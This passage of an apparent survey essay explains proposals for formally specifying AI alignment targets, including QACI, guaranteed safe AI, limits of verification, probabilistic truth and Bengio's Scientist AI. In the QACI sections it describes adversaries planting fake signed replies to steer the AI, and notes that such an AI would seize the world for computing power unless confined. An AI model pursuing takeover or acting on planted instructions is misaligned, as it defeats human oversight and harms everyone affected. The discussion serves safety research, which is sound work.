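The definition then looks for a reply in the futures of the altered world. It cannot look for a bare reply, because short strings occur everywhere and the easiest one to find would get the most mass. The person therefore has to sign the reply. If π is the reply and *H* is a hash function, which turns any input into a random-looking string of fixed length, the signed reply is

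Sign(π, *q*′) = *H*(π‖*q*′)‖π,

where ‖ joins two strings. The signature is 2³¹ bits long, about 268 megabytes, and depends on both the question and the reply. Such a string is very unlikely to occur unless someone computed it to answer that question. For each way of reading the world, the definition uses only the best-matching moments, which should be the ones soonest after the question.

The definition reads π as a formula in some agreed formal language and discards it unless it gives a scoring function *u*, which assigns every available action a number from 0 to 1. It then combines the scoring functions from all the universes and locations. In the simplest version,

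Score(*a*) = Σ weight × *u*(*a*).

The AI looks for an action with a high score and halts after choosing one. The action could be a command for a computer to run, and Leake expects that the command would almost certainly build and launch a better AI.

Random files and signed replies could exist in many universes, so the weights also depend on two very large recorded files, which Leake and Persson call observations. The AI's creators make one before the random question and the other after it, before they start the AI. The files might include much of the internet, the AI's code, a copy of a language model and an explanation of QACI. A universe gets weight only to the extent that the definition can find the question and both observations in it, with the second observation later than the question.

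### A case with two universes

Suppose the robot's owner is the person at the computer, and the AI can either file five of her papers or throw away all eight. Suppose also that only two universes contain the recorded strings: Universe 1, which is ours, and Universe 2, which is simpler. Someone in Universe 2 has planted copies of the strings, along with a reply that favours throwing the papers away.

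| | Universe 1 | Universe 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mass of the initial state | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Mass for finding the question and observations | 0.1 | 0.005 |
| Weight (the product) | 0.02 | 0.003 |
| Average score for filing | 0.8 | 0 |
| Average score for binning | 0.2 | 1 |

The averages for Universe 1 come from two replies. The owner's reply has a mass of 0.03 and scores filing at 0.9 and binning at 0.1. A garbled reading of the computer's memory has a mass of 0.01 and scores both at 0.5. The definition rescales these masses to add up to 1, giving 0.75 and 0.25, so filing averages 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.8. The planted reply in Universe 2 has a mass of 0.4, which rescales to 1.

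Filing then scores 0.02 × 0.8 + 0.003 × 0 = 0.016, and binning scores 0.02 × 0.2 + 0.003 × 1 = 0.007, so the AI files the papers. Without the rescaling, binning would score higher (0.00136, against 0.00064 for filing) because the planted reply is much easier to find than the owner's. Leake added the rescaling so that a universe would not lose weight merely because its answer was hard to locate.

The result also depends on the other numbers. The AI would throw the papers away if the planted strings became easier to find, so that the 0.005 rose above 0.02, or if the initial mass of Universe 1 fell below 0.05.

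### What QACI depends on

Like the recording in Christiano's definition, QACI's observations are real data that identify whose judgement counts. A false sentence in a copy of Wikipedia identifies our world just as well as a true one, because the definition depends only on where the string occurs. The files could still fail to single out our world.

The definition also depends on its priors. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI*, which describes an earlier version, warns that incidental details of how Turing machines are encoded could greatly affect the scores. Leake has philosophical reasons for making the mass of later moments fall slowly, but chose the exponent 2 mainly because it is simple and works. The formula would be precise under any of these choices, but different choices could favour different actions. The averaging rule is also provisional, and Leake and Persson suggest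 replacing it with a bargaining rule under which scoring functions would gain less from threats.

The hash function *H* is not yet fully specified. People must be able to compute it, but it must be too hard for the AI to compute by any method. It must also take longer to run than the intended programs *f* and *g* have time for. Otherwise, *f* could compute a signed reply itself instead of finding one in the world, and the result would not reflect anyone's thinking. Leake and Persson suggest using a hash that requires a quantum computer and restricting the AI to ordinary ones, but they leave a formal statement of the conditions for later. Choosing a specific hash function would complete that part of the formula, but it would not show that the function is hard enough to compute.

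Planted answers are the most serious threat. Leake hopes that random errors in location will have little effect once the scores are averaged, but an agent could plant easily found strings to influence the AI. *QACI* considers an AI that fills almost all the space it can reach with fake questions and answers. Requiring the real question to come before the AI, and using the earliest matching replies, should exclude these fakes. The timing rules give less protection against agents elsewhere in our universe or in other universes. Leake does not know whether quantum mechanics might let a distant superintelligence forge any string by trying all of them in different branches. Someone might also launch a dangerous AI during the hypothetical week, and that AI could then write the reply.

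Researchers disagree about how vulnerable a simplicity prior is to such manipulation. *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* finds some merit in the worry, because idealised prediction with this kind of prior ignores that the predictor is running on a computer inside the universe, but it has many reservations about whether the attack would work. One possible defence is to choose the action whose worst case is least bad across all the hypotheses that remain in doubt. *epistemic states as a potential benign prior* points out that an AI following this rule might never act, because some hypothesis would always make acting look bad.

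As with Christiano's definition, the AI could only estimate the result, but Leake expects a powerful AI to do this well enough. A commenter on Leake's dialogue objected that the AI would probably need to be strongly superintelligent before the scheme worked, and preferred a plan that let people increase an AI's abilities gradually. The AI would also need very secure confinement, because it would care only about the score of its one action. Leake acknowledges that it would take over the world if it could, to get more computing power for the calculation.

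Orthogonal made QACI its main line of research when it launched in 2023. In the launch announcement, *Orthogonal*, Leake expected significant progress within "months to years". In February 2026, Leake's profile on the forum LessWrong still featured that announcement and showed no newer work on QACI, and the published mathematics still had the gaps of the 2023 version. The work may have continued in private, since Orthogonal had said it would be cautious about publishing anything that might speed up the development of powerful AI.

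### Specifying safety instead of values

A less ambitious approach is to specify mathematically only what an AI must not do, leaving out the rest of human values. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of proposals that combine three parts. A world model describes mathematically how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier produces evidence that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. Ideally this evidence is a proof that others can check.

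For the household robot, the world model could give the probability of each possible outcome for the papers after each action. The specification could require that the chance of any paper becoming unreadable within an hour be at most 1 in 10,000. The verifier would reject throwing the papers away and would approve filing them if the model's estimate of the risk of an accident was low enough. It would also approve doing nothing, since the specification does not include a tidy desk as a goal.

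Unlike most reward functions, a safety specification must be possible to satisfy completely. Once the risk to the papers is below the limit, the robot gains nothing under the specification by reducing it further. Dalrymple and colleagues want this property because it removes the pressure to keep optimising, which tends to expose a proxy's flaws.

Their main argument for the approach is that testing cannot support a strong guarantee. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT before its release, and users found ways around its safety measures within a day. A self-driving car that completes a million miles safely has probably shown a low failure rate, but only for traffic like that in the test. If people start driving more aggressively around such cars, the estimate may no longer hold. A world model makes such assumptions explicit, so experts can examine them.

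The guarantee depends on how accurate the model is. In an example from Dalrymple and colleagues, an AI provably meets its specification for *n* steps according to the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. The AI then meets the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this lower bound is about 90% after 100 steps and 37% after 1,000.

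World models can also depend on data. Engineers can write a model of an aircraft by hand, but models of economies, ecosystems or people would probably have to be learned from data. Even with a perfect theory of physics, we would need observations of human cells to tell whether a molecule is poisonous. A specification might therefore mention no data, while judging whether a particular action meets it depends on a great deal of data. Mistakes in that data can then produce a false guarantee without changing the definition of safety.

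Human behaviour is especially hard to model. An accurate model of a person might be impossible to interpret, and Dalrymple and colleagues note that it would be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest listing a range of things each person might do and requiring the AI to be safe in every case. For example, the robot's model could allow for the flatmate moving any paper at any time, without predicting which one. But if the range is too wide, no useful action will be safe in every case.

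Critics argue that the world may be too complicated to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that the model can include its own uncertainty, and that every method of making AI safe relies on some assumptions about the world. They add that if an AI could reliably carry out dangerous plans, that would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. But the accurate model might exist only inside the dangerous AI, in a form that nobody could read or trust.

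### What engineers can specify, and the problem of harm

Engineers already write many formal safety specifications. They can bound the probability that a robot will collide with something, require a drone's controller to keep it in a safe region, and check security properties of physical equipment or medical device software. Each of these systems has a limited job, and its dangerous outcomes are fairly easy to describe in terms of position, speed or access.

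Dalrymple and colleagues arrange specifications on a scale from 0 to 7. At level 1, people judge safety by intuition, and at level 2, an AI interprets rules written in ordinary language. Level 3 covers handwritten specifications of limited properties. A level 4 specification is a logical formula whose terms can depend on neural networks. For example, the rule "never touch a pedestrian" might be exact except for the word "pedestrian", which a network trained on labelled pictures would apply. The training data would help determine what the rule forbids, and the rule could fail on people who looked unlike those in the pictures. Levels 5 and 6 aim to cover more without such opaque parts, either by having people audit AI-written pieces or by writing comprehensive specifications by hand. Level 7 would encode everything people might want in every situation, which is close to what coherent extrapolated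 volition aims for.

The difficulty grows as the AI's job becomes more general. To guarantee that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, developers need definitions of harm and of what it means for advice to cause it, along with a world model detailed enough to predict what will happen to the person who follows the advice. Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed formal definitions of harm and causation, but Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that neither is easy to formalise in general. Forbidding only advice that the chatbot believes is harmful would require a way to establish what it believes.

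Großmann gives an example in which even a careful definition of harm would not be enough. An AI helps a drug company improve a protein interaction, and everything known at the time suggests the work is harmless. Later, a new pathogen turns out to rely on a closely related interaction, so the same work could help someone cause harm. A specification that judged the work by its eventual consequences would depend on facts that nobody knew, or that did not yet exist.

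Dalrymple and colleagues mention, as one possibility, defining harm by how a group of wise people would judge an outcome. But this is indirect normativity again, and it would need to specify who the people are, how they reflect and what happens when they disagree. The programme avoids the hard definitions only where a narrower property is enough. For example, an AI that designs medicines could have a limit on how toxic its molecules may be, as long as developers accept that this does not cover every way a molecule could hurt someone.

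Supporters continued to develop the approach after 2024. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes routing a powerful AI's outputs through the three-part system instead of letting it act on the world directly. In the discussion of that post, critics said that most of the proposals were immature, or that they would need AI so capable that the plan would no longer matter. Some saw promise in using AI to make ordinary software more secure, though one commenter replied that this was not really an AI safety agenda. Shallow Review's *Guaranteed-Safe AI*, part of a 2025 survey of the field, notes that the approach does not require extracting an AI's hidden knowledge. The approach still needs a way to match the terms in a specification to things in the world model, a problem that a later section discusses.

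### Computational limits on verification

Even with an exact specification, checking whether an AI meets it can be extremely hard. Großmann collects results on the worst case. For networks made of ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs and output zero otherwise, verifying even simple properties is NP-complete, and every known method can take time that grows exponentially with the size of the network. Each unit can be on or off, so 30 units allow up to about a billion combinations and 300 allow up to about 2 × 10⁹⁰. Bergsträßer and colleagues showed in 2026 that verifying simple properties of a simplified version of the transformer, the type of network behind current language models, can take memory that grows exponentially.

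Some properties of programs are undecidable, meaning that no algorithm can correctly determine whether each program has them. For example, no verifier can always tell whether a program would ever delete its owner's files. For any program *P* that does not touch the files, we can write a new program that runs *P* and deletes them when *P* finishes. The new program deletes the files exactly when *P* halts, so such a verifier could decide whether any such *P* halts. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for all programs. Großmann cites a 2026 paper by Agarwal that applies similar reasoning to alignment. It shows that verifying a non-trivial alignment property is NP-hard for feed-forward networks, where information passes in only one direction, and undecidable for systems that can run any program. Agarwal also shows that a finite number of observations cannot generally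 certify such a property over an unlimited range of inputs.

The specification is still exact despite these results. The results also concern methods that must work for every system of a certain kind, and Großmann acknowledges that particular systems and properties may be much easier to check. Developers can design a system to be easy to verify. Suppose a huge network outputs a speed *v* for the household robot, and a short piece of code passes min(*v*, 10) to the motors, where 10 is the limit in some unit. Developers can then prove that the commanded speed never exceeds 10 without understanding the network.

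A verifier can be designed to approve only what it can prove safe and reject everything else, including many harmless actions. This avoids the undecidability result, which applies to a verifier that has to classify every program correctly. But the system needs something safe to do after a rejection, such as stopping where it is.

Dalrymple and colleagues also allow weaker guarantees, such as an upper bound on the probability of failure, and they expected progress in automated theorem proving to make full proofs much easier to produce. They do not require verifying the entire AI, because checking each output before it takes effect can be enough. This works well for a speed limit, since the verifier only has to check the commanded speed. To check a chatbot's advice, the verifier would need information about who would follow it and what would happen next, in addition to the exact words.

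## Truth as the target, from formal logic to the Bayesian posterior

The question of what happens to someone who follows a chatbot's advice has a correct answer, even if nobody can find it. People who disagree about what counts as harm can still agree on whether a prediction came true, so truth looks like an easier target than values. It is much easier in mathematics, but for statements about the world, the most detailed proposal replaces truth with a probability calculated from data.

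### Truth and proof in a formal language

Logicians can define truth exactly for the language of arithmetic, whose sentences concern the numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. An equation is true if both sides equal the same number. "Not φ" is true if φ is false, and "φ and ψ" is true if both parts are. "Every number *n* has property φ" is true if φ(0), φ(1), φ(2) and so on are all true. These rules cover sentences of any length and don't depend on data. They make every sentence either true or false, but checking a sentence about every number can take infinitely many steps. The definition therefore counts as a formal specification only if "unlimited computation" allows infinitely many steps.

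Mathematicians avoid the infinite checking by writing proofs. A formal proof is a finite series of steps, each of which follows from the axioms or from earlier steps by a fixed rule, so a program can check it. *Lean* (Freer and Subramanian, 2026), a set of MIT lecture notes, describes how the proof assistant Lean does this with a small program called the kernel. Users have to trust the kernel but not the author of the proof, who may be a stranger or an AI. This helps with what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) calls a "trust bottleneck": no mathematician can personally check every result they rely on.

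A proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 shows how far this standard extends. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, says that all the zeros of the zeta function, apart from some well-understood exceptions, lie on a single line in the complex plane. The function is closely connected to the distribution of the prime numbers. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the hypothesis with the company's AI model Claude and released the proof as 17 million lines of Lean code. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic's Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge had not yet mastered much of the surrounding mathematics. The Lean community and the maintainers of Mathlib, its main library, still certified "both the statement and the proof" a day later. They ran several independent checkers, two of which have been formally proved never to accept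 an incorrect proof.

The statement needed its own certificate because Lean also accepts a correct proof of the wrong statement. Before the certification, IBTimes UK's *What Is the Riemann Hypothesis?* (2026) pointed out that the files alone did not show that they expressed the intended claim. If the formal statement had covered only zeros up to a certain height, for example, a correct proof might have been far easier but would have left the hypothesis open. According to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026), the reviewers used two independent tools to confirm that the statement matched Mathlib's existing definition. The proof also relied only on Lean's three standard axioms, so it did not assume its conclusion as an extra axiom.

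If a formal statement matches the library's definition, people only have to judge whether that definition captures what Riemann meant. The definition is only a few lines long, and number theorists agree about what it should contain. A formal statement of "this medicine is safe" would be much harder to judge.

Proof is also a narrower target than truth. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms, and these are strong enough for basic arithmetic, then some true sentences of arithmetic have no proof from them. An AI system that earns a reward whenever Lean accepts its proof has an exact target, but that target leaves out the true sentences that have no proof in Lean.

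### Why a language cannot define its own truth

Making truth itself the target requires defining it in some language. Alfred Tarski proved in the 1930s that the language of arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. Logicians give each sentence φ a code number, written 'φ', so that formulas about numbers can describe sentences. In the version of Tarski's theorem that *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) uses, there is no arithmetical formula True(*x*) that, for every sentence φ, holds of 'φ' exactly when φ is true.

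The proof turns the ancient liar paradox into mathematics. Suppose such a formula exists. A standard result called the diagonal lemma provides, for any formula, a sentence that applies that formula to its own code number. Applied to "not True(*x*)", it gives a sentence *L* for which

*L* ⇔ not True('*L*').

But True was supposed to hold of '*L*' exactly when *L* is true, so

True('*L*') ⇔ *L*.

Together these make *L* equivalent to its own negation, which is impossible, so the formula cannot exist.

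Arithmetical truth is still precise despite the theorem, because mathematicians can define it in set theory, a richer language. Defining truth for set theory then takes a still richer language, and so on. *Infinitesimally False*, an essay on ways around the theorem, notes that this hierarchy fits ordinary English badly, since people can ask "Is it true?" about any English sentence. Under the hierarchy, an exact truth target can be defined for one formal language at a time, but no definition can cover every sentence of the language it is written in, at least without changing the rules of logic.

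### Probabilities in place of a truth predicate

Christiano, Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a partial way around Tarski's theorem by giving every sentence a probability. They did this at a workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI safety theory. MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) compares their approach with the two usual responses to the theorem. One is to move to a richer language, as Tarski did. The other is to leave some sentences neither true nor false, but this places no limit on how many sentences are undefined, and the language cannot test for them.

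*Walkthrough of "Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic"* starts with a theory *T*, such as standard set theory, and a function P that assigns each sentence a number from 0 to 1. P has to be coherent, meaning that the possible models of the language can be weighted so that P(φ) is the total weight of the models in which φ is true. P also assigns probability 1 to everything that *T* proves. The paper then adds a new symbol to the language, also written P, so that sentences can mention their own probabilities.

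Ideally, the function P and the symbol for it would match exactly. P would assign probability 1 to "the probability of φ is between *a* and *b*" whenever that was true, and only then. A version of the liar paradox rules this out. Let *G* be the sentence "P('*G*') < 1". If P(*G*) is less than 1, P must assign probability 1 to that fact, which is *G* itself, so P(*G*) = 1. If P(*G*) is 1, then P assigns probability 1 to "P('*G*') < 1", and an exact match would make P(*G*) less than 1. Both cases lead to a contradiction.

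The solution is to keep only one direction. For every sentence φ and all rational numbers *a* and *b*, the reflection principle requires that

if *a* < P(φ) < *b*, then P(*a* < P('φ') < *b*) = 1.

Now let *G* be "P('*G*') < 0.3". If P(*G*) were 0.2, P would have to assign probability 1 to the value being below 0.3. But that is what *G* states, so P(*G*) would be 1, not 0.2. If P(*G*) were 0.4, P would have to assign probability 1 to the value being above 0.3, so P(*G*) would be 0. The same reasoning rules out every value except 0.3. P then assigns probability 1 to the value being between 0.2999 and 0.3001, but only 0.3 to it being below 0.3. This small uncertainty about P's own values avoids the paradox. A fixed-point theorem from topology guarantees that some function P satisfies the principle for all sentences at once.

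However, P can describe its own values to any desired precision, but never exactly. It also cannot assign probability 1 to the general statement of the reflection principle, because doing so leads to a contradiction. The fixed-point proof shows that a suitable P exists but does not give a way to calculate it.

A bigger limitation for specifying a target is that the principle does not select one function. If *T* neither proves nor disproves some sentence φ, the same theorem applies to *T* with φ added and to *T* with "not φ" added, so one acceptable P gives φ probability 1 and another gives it 0. The result removes an obstacle to a system that reasons about its own beliefs, but it does not determine which beliefs the system should have.

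*How to express self-referential probability* instead adapts a construction by the philosopher Saul Kripke that leaves some statements about probability undetermined. *Infinitesimally False* proposes truth values that differ from 1 by less than any positive real number, but concedes that this might only recreate Tarski's hierarchy of languages.

Tarski's theorem also implies that no prior definable in arithmetic can give every true sentence of arithmetic probability 1 and every false one probability 0. If one did, "the prior gives φ probability 1" would define arithmetical truth within arithmetic, which the theorem rules out. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* uses this argument to show that a well-known type of prior, which covers both arithmetic and further statements, has no arithmetical definition. Since arithmetic can define anything a program can compute, no program can compute such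 a prior either, and a usable prior has to leave some mathematical questions uncertain.

### A target for statements about the world

Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the non-profit LawZero, proposes a system called Scientist AI to answer questions that no set of axioms can settle, such as whether it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030. Its central part, the Predictor, receives a statement and returns the probability that it is true. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives 0.05 as its example answer to the Montreal question.

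Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, define what this probability should be. Each valid statement in ordinary language, mathematics or code becomes a variable that is 1 if the statement is true and 0 if it is false. A causal model is a program that specifies how each variable depends on others and on chance. The prior *P*₀ gives every causal model some probability, ideally more to those with shorter descriptions. The dataset *D*ₙ is a series of *n* statements that someone has observed to be true. The target is the Bayesian posterior,

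*P*ₙ(·) = *P*₀(· | *D*ₙ).

To find *P*ₙ(*y*) for a statement *y*, one discards every possible world that conflicts with the data and works out what share of the remaining probability belongs to worlds where *y* is true. This calculation is far too large to do, so developers would train a neural network, *Q*, to approximate it. The training score would measure *Q*'s distance from *P*ₙ and reach zero only when the two agreed on every question.

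Suppose the household robot's only data are the owner's three ratings, and its prior allows only reward functions A and B, with equal probability. Both fit the ratings, so the posterior probability of "the owner wants the papers filed" is still 50%. When the target is a probability, this uncertainty is an acceptable answer. But the robot must also decide what to do, and that depends on how bad each mistake would be.

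Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor honest if its answers depend only on the prior, the kinds of model it considers and the data, and not on the effects those answers would have. They therefore rule out any training signal that rewards the Predictor for the consequences of its answers. An honest answer can still be false, as discussed in the section on correct feedback.

### Separating a claim from the fact that someone made it

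Most text is a poor source of observed truths, because people write to persuade and entertain, and are often wrong. Bengio and colleagues would therefore convert all the data into two kinds of record before training. A factual observation reports a direct measurement, the output of a program that someone has run, or a proven statement. Everything else becomes a communication act, which records who said what, where and when. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues give the example of Ptolemy, who wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth. His claim is false, but it is true that he wrote it.

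The dataset therefore contains "source S said X" but not X itself. The truth of X is a latent variable, which the system has to infer because nobody has observed it directly. Whenever a record reports a claim X, a second trained component, the Explainer, has to include "X is true" among the possible explanations for why the source said it. The Predictor then estimates the probability of that explanation.

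Suppose a neighbour and a local newspaper both state that a village well is contaminated, and a laboratory test of the water comes back clean. Let X be "the well is contaminated", with a prior probability of 20%. Each source has an 80% chance of making the claim if X is true and a 20% chance if it is false. The test has a 10% chance of coming back clean if X is true and a 90% chance if it is false. If the two sources are independent, the odds of X are

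(0.2 / 0.8) × (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.8 / 0.2) × (0.1 / 0.9) = 4/9,

which is a probability of about 31%. The two claims alone had raised it from 20% to 80% before the test brought it down.

The newspaper may have repeated what the neighbour said. If so, its report adds no evidence, and one of the factors of 4 disappears. The following table also includes a 50% chance that the newspaper copied, and shows the effect of a different prior.

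| How the newspaper got the claim | *P*ₙ(X) if the prior is 20% | *P*ₙ(X) if the prior is 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 31% | 64% |
| 50% chance that it copied | 14% | 40% |
| Certainly copied | 10% | 31% |

A hundred websites that copied the neighbour would also leave the probability at 10%. But a language model trained to continue text would become more likely to call the well contaminated if those websites were added to its training data. Fornasiere and colleagues make this point about an internet flooded with claims that the Earth is flat. In their design, each new claim gives the system more information about the people who make it, but does not necessarily make a flat Earth more probable.

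The example gives the reliability of each source in advance. The full system would have to infer it from the rest of the dataset, including how often each source had been right about things that somebody later measured.

The software must therefore sort the records correctly. If it filed the newspaper's sentence as a factual observation, X would be part of *D*ₙ and its posterior probability would be 100%, no matter how many clean tests there were. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and suggest checking the data and leaving more room for uncertainty. They specify only what the sorting must achieve, and do not yet have a finished algorithm for it. They also let designers give some scientific statements factual status, so someone has to decide which results are secure enough.

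### Why training should favour explanations over imitation

A system could in principle predict what people say without representing whether it is true. Bengio and colleagues argue that a good model of the data will usually include the facts, because facts cause many of the things people say. If a compound is poisonous, that one fact helps explain a chemist's paper, a warning label and a hospital report. A model without the fact needs a separate explanation for each. The prior favours short descriptions, so it should favour the model that includes the fact. Facts also constrain one another, whereas records of what two people said can both be accurate even if the people contradict each other.

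This argument needs evidence that depends on the facts themselves. In the well example, "people in the village believe the well is contaminated" explains the neighbour's and the newspaper's statements about as well as X does. It does not explain the laboratory result, so the test distinguishes X being true from X being widely believed. There may be no comparable measurement of a dead king's private motives.

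Bengio and colleagues discuss this objection for fields with few verified facts, where the system might never learn what a factual question means. They reply that training uses factual statements in every field, because the Explainer must always consider whether a reported claim is true. Measurements, replicated experiments and formal proofs would also teach the system directly how factual statements work, and the structure of language should help it apply this elsewhere. The same words express both a reported claim and the statement that it is true, so a variable with some hidden meaning would have to stay consistent with paraphrases, translations, contradictions and measurements.

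The reply gives reasons for optimism but proves little. Bengio and colleagues are open about which steps they assume.

| Step | Status |
|---|---|
| Software sorts the data into facts and communication acts | Required, with no finished algorithm |
| The Explainer considers the truth of each reported claim | Required by the design |
| Facts do much of the work of explaining what people say | Assumed, with an informal argument |
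| The system understands statements as people intend them | Assumed, with an informal argument |
| With enough training, *Q* approaches *P*ₙ on the questions it will receive | Assumed |
| Cases where *Q* is confident and *P*ₙ is not become rare | Proved from the previous assumption |

The proof in the last row is short, since a *Q* close to *P*ₙ cannot often be confident where *P*ₙ is not, but the assumption before it is the hard part. The two assumptions about explanation and meaning are testable. Bengio and colleagues suggest experiments such as asking the same question in different languages, or comparing answers to "X is true" and "someone said X", but have not yet reported results. They acknowledge that the design only partly solves the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (explained in a later section), because a network might contain beliefs that it never expresses in words.

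On safety, they prove that the probability of training a dangerous Predictor is at most the product of two factors. The first is the largest share of dangerous ones among untrained Predictors with similar scores, and the second is the most that training can multiply that share. They argue only informally that this product is small.

### How far the posterior is from the truth

Once the prior and the dataset are fixed, *P*ₙ is an exact mathematical object. Whether *P*ₙ(X) is below 50% has a definite answer, even if X concerns a thought that nobody ever expressed, and with enough computation that answer could be calculated without further judgement. In that sense the posterior is a formal specification, or at least a template for one, since Bengio and colleagues describe the kind of prior they want without choosing a particular one.

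Unlike truth, the posterior *P*ₙ is partly defined by the data, so the dataset cannot be wrong about *P*ₙ in the way the newspaper can be wrong about the well. *P*ₙ also assigns probabilities in situations that no training example covers, but these depend on the prior as well as the data. In the well example, changing the prior from 20% to 50% raised the posterior from 31% to 64% with the same evidence.

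Bengio and colleagues distinguish *P*ₙ from *P*\*, the unknown true distribution. More computing power can bring *Q* closer to *P*ₙ, but only better data or a better prior can bring *P*ₙ closer to *P*\*. Their argument that more data will help requires that the prior cover at least one correct causal model and that new data keep providing evidence about which models are correct. They also assume that the future works by the same causal mechanisms as the past. Even then, some statements will always remain uncertain. If the data leave out a hazard, even a perfectly honest Predictor may underestimate it, and the safety result does not cover harm from such mistakes.

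Sometimes the truth also depends on the answer. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if the Predictor publishes a low estimate, and a 90% chance if it publishes a high one, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Publishing either 10% or 90% would be accurate. Bengio and colleagues keep *P*ₙ well defined by asking what would happen if the system published a particular number. That gives each question a single answer, but accuracy alone still does not determine which number to publish. They leave that choice to separate code with explicit rules, which might select the accurate answer that leads to less harm.

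### Contested and moral claims

Bengio and colleagues argue that their design doesn't have to take sides in the philosophical dispute over whether moral claims can be true or false. For a claim like "torture is wrong", the dataset needs only the record that a particular person said it. Everyone can agree that this record is true, whatever they think about ethics. Similarly, "Red is the best color" becomes a fact about what somebody said or prefers.

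That keeps the records neutral, but the next step is harder. The Explainer has to consider the truth of every claim about the world, so somebody must decide whether "torture is wrong" is such a claim. If it is, the system will assign it a probability, and it is unclear what evidence should change that probability. No laboratory test bears on it as directly as the water test bears on the well. If it is not such a claim, the system can report who believes it and why, but not whether they are right. Bengio and colleagues limit their accuracy argument to claims that have a definite truth value, and they do not guarantee that the system would converge on the truth even for moral claims that have one.

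A Predictor could still answer many questions that matter for values. It could estimate whether the robot's owner would regret losing her papers, or whether an action breaks a clearly stated rule. LawZero emphasises that predicting whether an action violates a moral principle is different from caring about the principle.

The same limit affects the system's own safety check. Before releasing an answer, the system estimates how much doing so would raise the probability of a harmful event *H*, and it withholds the answer if the increase is too large. Designers choose *H* and can describe it in ordinary language. The posterior can then spread its probability over several readings of the description, and a dangerous reading can be enough to block an answer. Bengio and colleagues say that *H* need not be perfect for this purpose, and that choosing an *H* that could withstand strong optimisation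 would arguably solve the alignment problem by itself.

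## Letting data and written principles fix the target

When designers describe a harmful event to Scientist AI in ordinary language, they rely on the system to understand the words roughly as people do. Developers of current language models rely on the same shared understanding of words for almost the whole alignment target. They collect ratings and write principles, but leave words such as "fair" and "kind" undefined.

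There is a good case for this. Hardly anyone can define "kind", yet most people can see that throwing away a flatmate's unopened letters would be unkind. They learned the word from examples and corrections, and can apply it to choices they have never faced. A language model learns from far more examples, in text where people call things kind or unkind and argue about it. The owner's three ratings fit reward functions A and B equally well, but a robot built on a language model would also have learned from many accounts of people hunting for lost tax records. In those accounts, putting something out of sight is different from keeping it usable, so the robot has some reason to file the papers even before anyone rates a desk.

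Written principles also let outsiders take part in setting the target. Juggins quotes OpenAI on pilot studies in which about 1,000 people reviewed its models' behaviour and commented on proposed rules. Far fewer people could judge whether QACI uses the right prior over universes.

### How ratings and documents become targets

Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, use "alignment target" more narrowly than usual to mean a data structure that developers can turn into an objective function and then approximately optimise in training. A set of ratings qualifies because a reward model trained on it gives every possible answer a score.

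Data other than the ratings also influence that score. Anthropic trained its early reward models on preferences from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia edits before training them on crowd workers' choices. Votes on programming questions therefore helped shape what "helpful" meant, as did the text from which the models first learned language.

A constitution influences training through a model that reads it. In Anthropic's original method, a model wrote harmful answers and revised them to fit the principles, and developers fine-tuned a model on the revisions. A model also used the principles to choose between pairs of answers, and those choices helped train a reward model. People still supplied the helpfulness ratings. Claude's current constitution is about 20,000 words long, according to Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026), in *Scaling Laws*, and Anthropic uses it in both supervised and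 reinforcement learning. OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec.

A finished reward model is formally exact, but its content comes from data. A constitution is inexact because someone or something has to interpret it. Naming a particular language model as the official interpreter would make it exact, but a different model would decide some cases differently.

Klingefjord and colleagues discuss the most minimal version of this approach, in which a constitution has a model judge its own answers by a word like "good" or "wise" and relies on what the model has already learned to interpret that word. They think this could work, but they object that nobody could tell which values the model was using, and that these might be average values, or values biased by the training text, when better ones were available.

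Much of the field leaves "values" undefined without arguing for doing so. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026), a review led from Google Research, collected 576 papers that cite four influential works on training with human feedback, and analysed the 94 that were centrally about aligning AI with values. Of these, 79% neither defined nor described values, 82% used preferences as a stand-in, and 87% relied on some form of utility maximisation. Only 9% specified whose values they meant. Preferences were so common partly because the review started from work on human feedback, and the 79% is approximate because pairs of readers agreed only about 75% of the time on whether a paper defined values. Substituting preferences for values still matters, because a preference carries much less information than a value. Someone who picks the shorter of two answers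 may care about brevity, or may just be in a hurry.

### Values cards and norms at every level

Klingefjord and colleagues try to record the values behind such choices. Following the philosopher Charles Taylor, they define values as criteria for choosing that are "not merely instrumental". Someone picking a restaurant for a reunion with a close friend might check that it is open and that it is quiet enough for an intimate conversation. Only the second criterion reflects something the person cares about for its own sake.

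A chatbot interviews each participant about a situation and writes a "values card" listing what that person pays attention to when choosing well. Participants then compare cards for the same situation and say whether someone who moved from one to the other would have become wiser. These judgments form a moral graph with entries of the form (context, card 1, card 2), where card 2 is the wiser. In the desk example, card 1 might be about how calm the room looks, and card 2 about having space to work and still being able to find what matters. A participant would judge card 2 wiser if it kept what mattered in card 1 and added something card 1 missed.

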